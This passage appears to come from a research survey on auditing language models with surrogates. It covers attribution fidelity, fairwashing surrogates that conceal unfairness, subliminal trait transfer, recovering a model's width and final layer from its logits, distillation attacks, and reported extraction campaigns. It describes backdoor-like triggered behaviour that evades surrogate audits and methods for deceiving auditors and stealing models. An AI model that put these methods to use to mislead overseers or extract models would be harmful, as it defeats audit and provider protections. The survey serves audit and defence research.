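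Another internal measurement, the distance a model's final internal vector moves when a sentence is deleted, did better. For passage sentences, this distance in an open model explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's deletion effects. Across all segments it explained only 10.8%, because deleting part of the instructions moves the vector a long way but hardly changes the answer. Measurements inside a surrogate can therefore help predict a target's responses, but an auditor has to check which ones do.

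The difference between prediction and attribution fidelity also needs careful interpretation, because two models can have high prediction fidelity just by separating true statements from false ones. Suppose both models answer every question correctly, with log-odds that vary around +5 for true statements and −5 for false ones. If half the statements are true and the variation has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated between the models, the r² is about 0.92 over all prompts but zero within either class. Much of this effect appeared on BoolQ, where median prediction fidelity was 0.498 and attribution fidelity was 0.428 among true statements, compared with 0.407 and 0.429 among false ones.

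On prompts from a single class that both models answered correctly, the order reversed, and predictions scored about 0.2 while attributions scored more than 0.5. The high overall score for predictions therefore mostly reflects agreement on which answer is right, and it is too simple to say that models agree on the answer but disagree on the reasons. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because ranking the 55 pairs of models by it gave nearly the same order as ranking them by attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94).

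### Prompts on which a surrogate's explanation carries over

A surrogate can be more reliable on some prompts than it is on average. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such prompts with Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate and GPT-4o as the target. They scored each prompt by its support, the most that deleting any single sentence of the passage weakened Qwen's answer. On the third of prompts with the strongest support, the sentence with the largest effect on Qwen's answer also had the largest effect on GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest.

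On the strong-support prompts, guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question 63% of the time. The surrogate's 82% is higher than both, but word matching alone would achieve much of that rate. All six closed or remotely hosted targets showed the same split, with match rates of 76–86% on the strong-support prompts and 43–53% on the others. The auditor can calculate support without querying the target. Qwen's confidence in its answer was not a good substitute for support, because the match rate was slightly lower on its most confident third of prompts than on the rest.

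But the method works worst on "false" answers and on the target's mistakes, where an auditor most needs it. Qwen answered "true" on most of the strong-support prompts, usually because one sentence stated the answer. A "false" answer often rests on something the passage leaves out, which no deletion can reveal. When Qwen answered "false", the match rate on strong-support prompts was only 53–68%. When a target answered wrongly but Qwen answered correctly, the rate fell to 40–49%.

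The study did not fit any surrogates, but one experiment suggests what fitting might leave unchanged. On a benchmark where models judge whether one statement follows from another, the researchers replaced the system prompt with more structured versions. Average prediction fidelity rose from 0.385 to 0.480. But the changes a new prompt caused in one model's log-odds explained only 9% of the variation in the changes it caused in another's. Even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose predictions had an r² of 0.84, the figure was only about 10%. Making two models' answers more alike evidently doesn't guarantee that they respond alike to a change.

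### Comparing a mimic with the facts

Auditors of simpler systems can use a surrogate that people can read. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) studies risk scores, such as a lender's estimate of how likely a borrower is to default. It assumes the auditor can't query the system and has only a file of past cases, with each person's features, score and eventual outcome.

They train two models on this file. A mimic model learns to predict the scores, and an outcome model learns to predict what actually happened. Both have the same additive form:

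prediction = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each function hᵢ gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, and hᵢⱼ gives the contribution of a pair of features. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum gives the log-odds. The auditor can plot a feature's contribution in both models and subtract one from the other. If belonging to some group adds 0.4 to the mimic's prediction and 0.1 to the outcome model's, on the same scale, the score assigns the group more risk than its outcomes justify.

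Tan and colleagues first checked the method on systems they partly understood. One was a published formula for the risk that someone stopped by New York police is carrying a weapon, which gives three features weights of 3, 1 and 1. The mimic recovered those weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The Chicago police had released 16 features and stated that their score used eight of them. The mimic gave weight only to those eight, and the features it left out included race and sex.

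They then audited COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, using records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a Florida county. The mimic and the outcome model agreed closely on how the number of prior offences affected risk. But the mimic gave African Americans and women a higher risk, and white people a lower one, than the outcomes supported.

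One objection is that the mimic didn't copy COMPAS well. Its typical error was 2 points on a 1-to-10 scale, and more complex models did no better. Tan and colleagues reply that the two models share the same data, features and form, so differences between them are more likely to come from the scores. The close agreement on prior offences supports this but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the data may lack something that COMPAS uses.

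The researchers tested for missing features by comparing the two models' errors. If a missing feature influences the scores and also helps predict outcomes, both models should make larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other systems. Adding 3,000 people to the mimic's training data barely reduced its error, which also suggests missing features rather than too few cases.

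A missing feature that is correlated with race could make the mimic give weight to race even if COMPAS never received race as an input. Tan and colleagues include race on purpose, since a system can produce racially biased scores without using it. Their result therefore supports the claim that COMPAS scores differ by race in a way that the recorded features and outcomes don't explain, but not the claim that COMPAS uses race. The researchers point out that the outcomes may be biased too, so they are an imperfect standard of fairness.

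### Surrogates that hide unfairness

A company could build a surrogate to mislead its auditors. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to find a readable surrogate that agrees with an unfair model on most decisions but looks much fairer. They define fidelity as the share of cases on which the two agree. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

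(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λK

where the error is the share of the model's decisions that the rules get wrong, K is the number of rules, and β sets how strongly the search favours apparent fairness.

The hidden model used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. LaundryML found a rule list with a fidelity of 0.908 and an unfairness of 0.058. A tool that ranks features by importance placed gender second for the hidden model and last for the rule list. LaundryML can also explain individual decisions. For every rejected woman in the test, it found a rule list that gave her the same decision as the hidden model and showed no unfairness among people similar to her.

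A surrogate with high fidelity can still misstate a model's unfairness by a wide margin. Suppose a model approves 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a difference in approval rates of 0.13. A surrogate that rejects 36 of the approved men and approves 36 more women has a difference of 0.058, yet it agrees with the model on 96.4% of decisions. When the groups are of equal size, a surrogate that is wrong on a share e of decisions can misstate the difference by up to 2e. A fidelity of 0.908 therefore allows an error of up to 0.184, which is more than the unfairness of the census model. To guarantee the difference to within 0.01, the surrogate would need a fidelity of at least 99.5%.

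In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a misleading surrogate's fidelity stayed about the same on people it wasn't designed for, and even when they compared the surrogate with a different hidden model. The 2019 experiments had found slightly lower fidelity on new cases. On four datasets, the 2021 surrogates showed less than half the hidden models' unfairness and still had fidelities above 81% to 96%, depending on the dataset. Honest surrogates of the same type had only slightly higher fidelity, so auditors can't detect the manipulation from a fidelity score.

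Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring how much unfairness varies among all surrogates with high fidelity. If equally faithful surrogates range in unfairness from 0.05 to 0.15, a company that presents the one at 0.05 has proved very little. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes another check, which compares the surrogate's fidelity between groups and treats a large difference as suspicious. That check would miss the surrogate in the example above, which is right about 96.4% of men and 96.4% of women. An auditor would have to notice that its errors all disadvantage men or favour women. The same paper reports that no method can rule out fairwashing in general.

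Auditors with query access can avoid the problem by measuring the target's approval rates directly. They should use realistic cases, because some explanation methods query a model with artificially altered inputs, and researchers have built models that are biased on real people but look fair on such inputs. A surrogate fitted to a model's answers on those inputs would also look fair.

### Behaviour that never reaches the surrogate

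A surrogate can't learn rare or triggered behaviour that its samples don't contain, so even an honest auditor can miss important problems. Suppose the target model writes insecure code only when a prompt mentions a particular company. If none of the prompts used to fit the surrogate mention that company, the auditor could examine every weight in the surrogate and find no trace of the trigger.

Auditors should fit or test a surrogate on prompts chosen to provoke the behaviour that concerns them. This helps with triggers they can guess, but there are far too many possible phrases to try them all, and examining the surrogate's internals won't reveal a trigger that it never learned.

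A surrogate can also show a flaw that the target lacks, because it inherits behaviors from its own base model that fitting may not remove. If the surrogate gives worse advice to some users than to others, the cause may lie in the base model, the fitting or the target. The auditor has to repeat the test on the target to find out.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Under some conditions, a surrogate picks up a trait that its training data doesn't show. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the experiment:

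1. Give a teacher model a system prompt telling it that it loves cats.
2. Have it continue thousands of sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining 10,000 or so answers, without the prompt about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats much more than it did before training. In the original experiments this happened when teacher and student started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on that shared start, and a simplified version shows why the subject of the data may not matter. Let a be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in the outputs on number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the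 student's by Ja. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJa, where η is the learning rate. The part of this movement that points towards the teacher is proportional to

aᵀJᵀJa = ‖Ja‖²

which is never negative. Learning to write the teacher's numbers therefore pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, including weights that affect its opinion of cats.

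Suppose the numbers a model generates depend on the sum of two weights, and its preference for cats depends only on the first. If the teacher's weights are higher than the student's by 2 and 1, its numerical output is higher by 3. A training step with η = 0.1 then raises both of the student's weights by 0.3, which increases its preference for cats. In a student with a different base model, the numbers might depend only on weights that don't affect this preference, so the same training would leave it unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues along these lines that the two models must share the structures that connect a bias to a shift in the numbers.

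Later experiments show that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small open models on number sequences from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher:

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
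|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither, though both were Pythia models | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the animal, in percentage points. Preferences passed between unrelated models more often than chance would explain, but the effect was usually small. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the students became worse at ordinary language. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities on their own text, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, but an outsider fitting a surrogate to a closed model rarely has those probabilities.

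Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments with LoRA, it was strongest at intermediate ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't essential. The finding that the effect depends on context is more useful to an auditor. One Qwen student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt it had seen in training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%. An auditor who tested the surrogate only with an empty system prompt would have missed most of the preference.

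Testing for one expected trait may also be too narrow, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can acquire related traits as well as the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) looks for the trait directly in the student's LoRA weights, using directions that correspond to words in the base model, and identifies it without seeing the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead searches for a prompt that would explain the training data's peculiarities. That paper also examines how selecting pairs of preferred and rejected answers can favour a trait even if the text never mentions it. This effect carries over to different student models, unlike the classic effect with numbers.

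These results suggest that most surrogates of closed models are unlikely to reveal a hidden trait by accident. The outsider usually starts from a different base model, has only text, and can't know which context would bring the trait out. If a surrogate does show an unexpected preference, the auditor can help explain it with a control like the one Tang and colleagues used, fitting a second surrogate from the same base model and with the same prompts to text from another model. A preference that appears in both surrogates probably didn't come from the target.

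### What an audit may claim

An auditor who has only a file of past decisions can report patterns, such as a group whose scores are higher than its outcomes justify, but can't tell whether a decision would have changed if the same person had lived at a different address.

An auditor who can send prompts and read the answers can test such changes directly. If a model answers "yes" in 800 of 1,000 samples, but in only 600 of 1,000 after the auditor deletes a sentence, the drop is 20 percentage points with a standard error of 2 points. This supports a claim about the target itself, for that prompt and that version, as long as the provider didn't swap the model between the two sets of samples. Checking every word this way would take about 146 altered prompts per BoolQ question, because the prompts averaged about 146 words, including the instructions. The auditor can narrow the search by using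 a surrogate to choose which changes to test, and then confirm the most promising ones on the target.

With log-probabilities, an auditor can measure effects that sampling can't detect. GPT-4.1's log-odds on some BoolQ questions exceeded 30, so the less likely answer would turn up about once in 10 trillion samples. The auditor can also calculate attribution fidelity for the task and report how well the surrogate's explanations predict the target's responses. Chlenski and colleagues recommend doing this instead of assuming that a surrogate is valid. They also advise choosing a change to the prompt that suits the claim being tested. Deleting sentences is a good way to test which evidence a model uses, but a poor way to test claims about its internal circuits.

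An auditor who also has the surrogate's weights can test whether something measured inside the surrogate predicts how the target responds. If it does, the auditor would be justified in using that measurement to forecast the target's behaviour. This wouldn't show that the target contains the same mechanism, because the test uses only the target's outputs. To support that claim, someone with access to the target's weights would have to find the mechanism there, disable it and check that the behaviour changes.

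## What outputs reveal exactly about a model's structure

A surrogate imitates its target's behaviour but does not show how the target is built. If an interface returns enough numbers, however, outsiders can calculate some facts about the target's structure directly, much as Tramèr and colleagues solved for the weights of a logistic regression. Such calculations are easy to confuse with imitation. Zhao and colleagues list the best-known one among attacks that copy a model's abilities, although it recovered a single layer and no abilities.

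### Why a model's scores reveal its width

Recall that a language model scores each token by combining its final internal vector with a fixed vector for that token. Call the internal vector h and its length d, the hidden width. If the rows of a matrix W hold the token vectors, the raw scores, or logits, are

ℓ = W h

The model then converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. OpenAI's babbage-002, for example, has a vocabulary of 101,281 tokens and a width of 1,536.

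Suppose a model has only four tokens and a width of two, and three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (2, −1) and (4, 3):

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| D | (2, −2) | −2 | 6 | 2 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can still see that the third column is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would add a column that is also a combination of the first two, because every pair of numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (2, −1). The number of independent columns, called the rank, therefore stays at two.

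The same holds at any size. The logits for n prompts form a matrix L = W H, where H contains the n hidden vectors, and the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor. So the rank of L is at most d, and with more than d varied prompts it normally equals d. The outsider can also use log-probabilities, after subtracting each column's average to remove the constant shared by the entries in that column.

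Rounding errors make real columns slightly independent, so researchers compute singular values, which measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction. The singular values drop sharply after the d-th. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found the drop at 2,047 for an open model with a width of 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, they found it at 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 directions.

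### How much of the final layer the scores fix

The logits also determine most of W. What they leave open is the choice of coordinates for the hidden vector. In the example, doubling W's first column and halving the first number in every hidden vector changes none of the scores. More generally, for any invertible d × d matrix G,

W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

so an outsider can recover W only up to an unknown G. For a model of babbage-002's size, G has about 2.4 million entries and W has 156 million.

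Most models also rescale the hidden vector just before the final layer, which places it on a sphere and the logits on an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid would narrow G to a rotation. As Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, the rotation can't be recovered from logits, because rotating every hidden vector and applying the opposite rotation to W leaves all outputs the same.

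The ellipsoid is much harder to find than the rank. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that the necessary queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. By the paper's rough extrapolation, the computation for the largest model would then take thousands of years.

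### What researchers recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues tested the rank argument on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
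| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the final layer only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. With the best G, the typical error in a weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. By comparison, a random matrix was off by about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

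Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) made the same discovery independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would explain the higher measured rank. But babbage-002's width of 1,536 isn't a power of two, so the convention is weak evidence. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

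They also inferred that the model probably used about seven billion parameters for each token, which is even less certain because a model's width doesn't determine its number of layers. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, so a model with a width of 4,096 would have about 6.4 billion in 32 layers or 12.9 billion in 64. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more in total.

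Outputs can also identify the model that produced them. In the example, C's logit always equals A's plus B's, so the model could not have produced the logits (1, 2, 4, −2). Finlayson and colleagues tested a complete set of next-token scores from one training checkpoint of a small open model. The scores fitted the subspace of that checkpoint but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. This method is far more precise than attribution methods that work from text, but it requires the scores, which text found on a website doesn't include.

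An auditor could use the same subspace to interpret changes in a service. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only earlier layers. If the subspace changes too, the provider has altered the final layer.

### How providers changed their interfaces

Both groups relied on interfaces that returned log-probabilities and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. OpenAI had already stopped returning log-probabilities for the customer's prompt in 2023. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their results, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive.

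Making the attack more expensive protected models only partly. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that finding the subspace of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $400 to $2,700 with log-probabilities and about $16,000 with logit bias alone. They knew of no method that worked without logit bias. In 2025 they reported that a few OpenAI models still allowed the necessary queries. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues reported in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) that the major models no longer allowed them by July 2026.

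Providers could instead disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues showed how to add small random components that made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024, so an outsider can't be sure that a measured width is genuine. Ordinary noise is less reliable, because someone who repeats a prompt can average it away. Boyle and colleagues therefore generate the noise from the hidden vector with a secret key, so the same prompt always gets the same noise. They combined this noise with a transformation that helps preserve the order of the tokens, and the combination resisted all the attacks they tried and kept output quality high.

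The order of the tokens alone would still reveal a lot. The example model can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orders of four tokens, and it can never put A first. A ranks above C only if B's logit is negative, and above D only if A's logit is less than twice B's. If both conditions hold, A's logit is lower than B's, so A ranks below B.

In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) recovered the width and an approximate final layer of a small open model from its complete token rankings. Their proof that the method works assumes Gaussian hidden vectors, but real ones are only roughly Gaussian. The approximation was too coarse to reproduce the model's set of possible rankings. They also proved that finding a matrix that fits a given set of rankings is NP-hard in general. A ranking of only the top few hundred or few thousand tokens,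 depending on the model, could identify the model without exposing its final layer.

### Learning a whole low-rank model

Recovering W gives an outsider one layer. Separate theoretical work studies when queries are enough to learn the distribution over whole texts. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) consider a table for each point in the text, with a column for every possible opening up to that point and a row for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that opening. They assume that every such table has rank at most S. Hidden Markov models, early text generators that move at random among S hidden states, satisfy this assumption.

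The learner chooses openings and receives one random continuation for each query, so it sees only text. Liu and Moitra prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, it can learn a distribution within total variation distance η of the target. The number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially with S, the vocabulary size, the text length and 1/η. The learner can sample from the learned distribution but does not recover the target's weights.

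The ability to choose the openings that a model continues is essential for learning some low-rank models efficiently. Some of these models generate random bits, then a final bit that usually indicates whether an odd number of certain secret positions contain a 1. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can find those positions from random samples alone.

Modern language models have low-rank logits, but their probabilities need not be low-rank. In the example, the width is two, yet all three columns become linearly independent once the logits are converted into probabilities. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, therefore study logits over longer texts. Each row of their table is an opening, each column is a continuation plus one candidate for the next token, and each entry is that token's logit. W's shape limits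 the rank for a single next token but not for this larger table.

They nevertheless found approximate low-rank structure in OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models with one to seven billion parameters. An untrained OLMo model lacked it, so the structure comes from training. The singular values decline gradually, without the sharp drop that reveals the width, so no single rank is correct.

The structure was strong enough for the researchers to generate text with it. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted combination of nonsense prompts, then generated a continuation by combining the model's logits for the nonsense prompts. This method's predictions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint. But the researchers had to query the model with the target prompt to find the weights, so only the generation step worked without it.

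If the larger table has rank exactly d, the model is equivalent to a simple one that multiplies a vector of d numbers by a different matrix after each token. Golowich and colleagues prove that a learner can efficiently approximate such a model's distribution if it can request the logits of every possible next token after any opening. They also show that random text samples aren't enough in general, for the reason given earlier.

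Their follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), extends the theorem to tables that are only approximately low-rank. The extended theorem requires the average error of the best rank-d approximation to fall as fast as 1/d^C, for some large constant C. In OLMo2-1B, the error fell at only about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires about 1,000 times the rank, so the theorem doesn't yet cover the models that inspired it. With a simplified version of the algorithm, they learned a rank-4,000 imitation of a tiny story-writing model. The imitation produced readable but clumsy sentences, such as "One day was a little girl".

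### What stays hidden, and what text alone allows

The final layer reveals little about the layers before it. In the example, many different computations could have produced the hidden vector (4, 3). Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past one layer, because the earlier layers are nonlinear. Khilar built a small network in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one earlier matrix could change without affecting any output. That share is so high because the inputs used only 8 of 64 available directions, but in any network, outputs can't reveal weights that no input uses.

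W also doesn't show which documents the developer used for training or what they intended. A model deliberately trained to favour its developer's products could produce the same logits as one that came to favour them by accident.

Logits can reveal details of the input that the query didn't ask about. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), classifiers that saw only the top 20 logits predicted such details with better than random accuracy.

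Counting answers is far too slow for measuring the width when the interface returns only text. Suppose the tokens needed to measure a width of 4,096 each have a probability of about one in a million. Estimating one of these probabilities to within about 10% would take 100 million answers to the same prompt, and repeating this for more than 4,096 prompts would take over 400 billion. If the interface also excludes unlikely tokens, as those of newer Claude models do, their logits can't be estimated from any number of answers.

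The rank argument can fail for a model that does hidden reasoning before it answers. The frequencies of its visible answers average over many lines of reasoning, each with its own hidden vector, and the logarithm of an average of probabilities needn't equal W h for any h. In the example, an equal mixture of the distributions for the first two prompts matches no hidden vector. So even perfect estimates of the model's answer probabilities might not reveal its width.

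## Copying capabilities, and how providers resist it

People who want to copy a target model's abilities, such as writing code, have to train a surrogate on its answers, because knowing the model's width doesn't reproduce those abilities. Security researchers call this functional extraction.

Such a surrogate may copy the target's skill, its behaviour or both. Suppose the target answers 80 of 100 exam questions correctly. A surrogate that also gets 80 right has the same skill. If it gives the same 20 wrong answers, it has copied the target's behaviour too, and the two models agree on all 100 questions. If it gets 20 other questions wrong, they agree on only 60. A company that wants a cheaper product doesn't need to copy the target's mistakes, but an auditor needs a surrogate that reproduces them.

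### From imitating style to learning from reasoning

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated the imitations' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the training data didn't cover well, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They matched ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and the raters often missed the errors. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

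Reasoning models give a surrogate more to learn from, because their output includes the working as well as the answer. The answer "42" is only a token or two, while a worked solution may contain thousands. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned open models on about 800,000 samples, mostly worked solutions, that it had prepared with its own reasoning model. One of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, then scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same base model by reinforcement learning instead.

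DeepSeek owned the teacher and could read all of its reasoning, but customers of closed models often receive only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports Anthropic's test of how much difference this makes. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. When trained on summarised reasoning, it scored 71.8%, which is 8.6 points lower. The article doesn't give the student's score before training, so these figures don't show how much it gained from Claude in total.

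Training on worked solutions doesn't guarantee a large gain. In the competition mathematics experiment described earlier, plain fine-tuning on a larger Qwen model's solutions raised a small Qwen model's score by only 1.7 points.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

Papers on extraction use different targets, prompts and budgets, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks with the same pair of models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using 1,000 queries, and repeated four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries.

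They measured capability as average accuracy on six public tests of science, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics. For fidelity, they compared the two models' answers to 3,000 other prompts using BERTScore, which matches words by meaning. On the scale they used, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score about 0.

Four of the attacks are SeqKD (plain fine-tuning), GAD, SODA and LoRD. Model Leeching puts its queries into templates and trains only on the short answer it extracts from each response. QEDKS starts from a few seed questions and adds follow-ups.

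| Attack | Capability, 100 queries | Capability, 1,000 | Capability, 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 | Fidelity, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
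| LoRD | – | 57.4% | – | – | 0.289 | – |
| GAD | – | 55.8% | – | – | 0.148 | – |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ranking of attacks depends on the metric. With 1,000 queries, Model Leeching matched the best attacks on capability but had the lowest fidelity. QEDKS had the highest fidelity but was two points behind on capability. Evidently, a surrogate trained on bare answers can stop writing like the target and still be able to answer test questions as well as before.

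The methods' rankings also changed from test to test. GAD scored highest on school mathematics, with 86.1%, and lowest on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 35.1%. Plain fine-tuning scored 84.8% on mathematics and 58.6% on MMLU. The mathematics test requires the surrogate to write out a solution, whereas for MMLU the researchers compared the log-probabilities it gave to the listed options. GAD's surrogate could still solve problems, but its log-probabilities had become much less useful, which fits the earlier point that mode-seeking training can damage scores.

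The paper gives no capability score for the eight-billion-parameter surrogate before training, so it doesn't establish that any attack copied any skill. Using a hundred times as many queries changed the capability score by −0.2 points for plain fine-tuning and +0.6 for SODA, which suggests that the attacks copied little. The surrogate was already a competent assistant from the target's family, and its existing abilities probably account for most of these scores.

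Fidelity fell sharply when plain fine-tuning used 10,000 queries, even though the surrogate had seen far more of the target's text. The share of repeated four-token sequences within its answers also rose from 12% to 46%. That much repetition suggests that training went wrong, so the drop in fidelity is weak evidence that more data makes imitation worse.

Some of the rankings may depend on how the researchers set up each method. They gave GAD's discriminator ten warm-up steps rather than a full pass over the data, although GAD's developers had found that without this stage, GAD did worse than plain fine-tuning. For SODA, they took the rejected answers from an already fine-tuned surrogate instead of the untrained one. What appears to be the same plain fine-tuning setup scored 61.1% in one comparison and 58.3% in another, so differences of a point or two between attacks mean little.

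### The reported campaigns

Companies have accused competitors of doing this on a far larger scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names six of them and says the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

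| Company | Exchanges in Anthropic's February account | Exchanges in its September account | Named in the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days | Yes |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days | No |
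| SenseTime | – | No count | No |
| StepFun | – | – | Yes |

The number of exchanges a company has with a model can differ from the number of training examples it obtains. Over one ten-day period, most of the Zhipu exchanges that Anthropic counted came from using Claude to clean up text Zhipu had already collected. The companies also used Claude to grade answers or write training software. SenseTime reportedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which a count of its own requests would miss.

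Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It says that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its Kimi model, and that some of these requests contained confidential company data. If the allegation is right, anyone who fitted a surrogate to samples from the affected Kimi service at that time may have fitted it partly to Claude. Outsiders could have tested the allegation without Anthropic's records by comparing samples from the supposed Kimi with samples from Claude.

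Most of the other claims rest on evidence that only the accusers hold. Anthropic can observe requests, accounts, payments and network addresses, but it had to infer who was behind them. In a February post, it cited matching addresses, shared payment methods, metadata that fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans. It also said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The post describes this evidence without reproducing it. It is even harder to establish from the exchanges with Claude what a company did with the answers, such as whether Alibaba used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, as Anthropic says.

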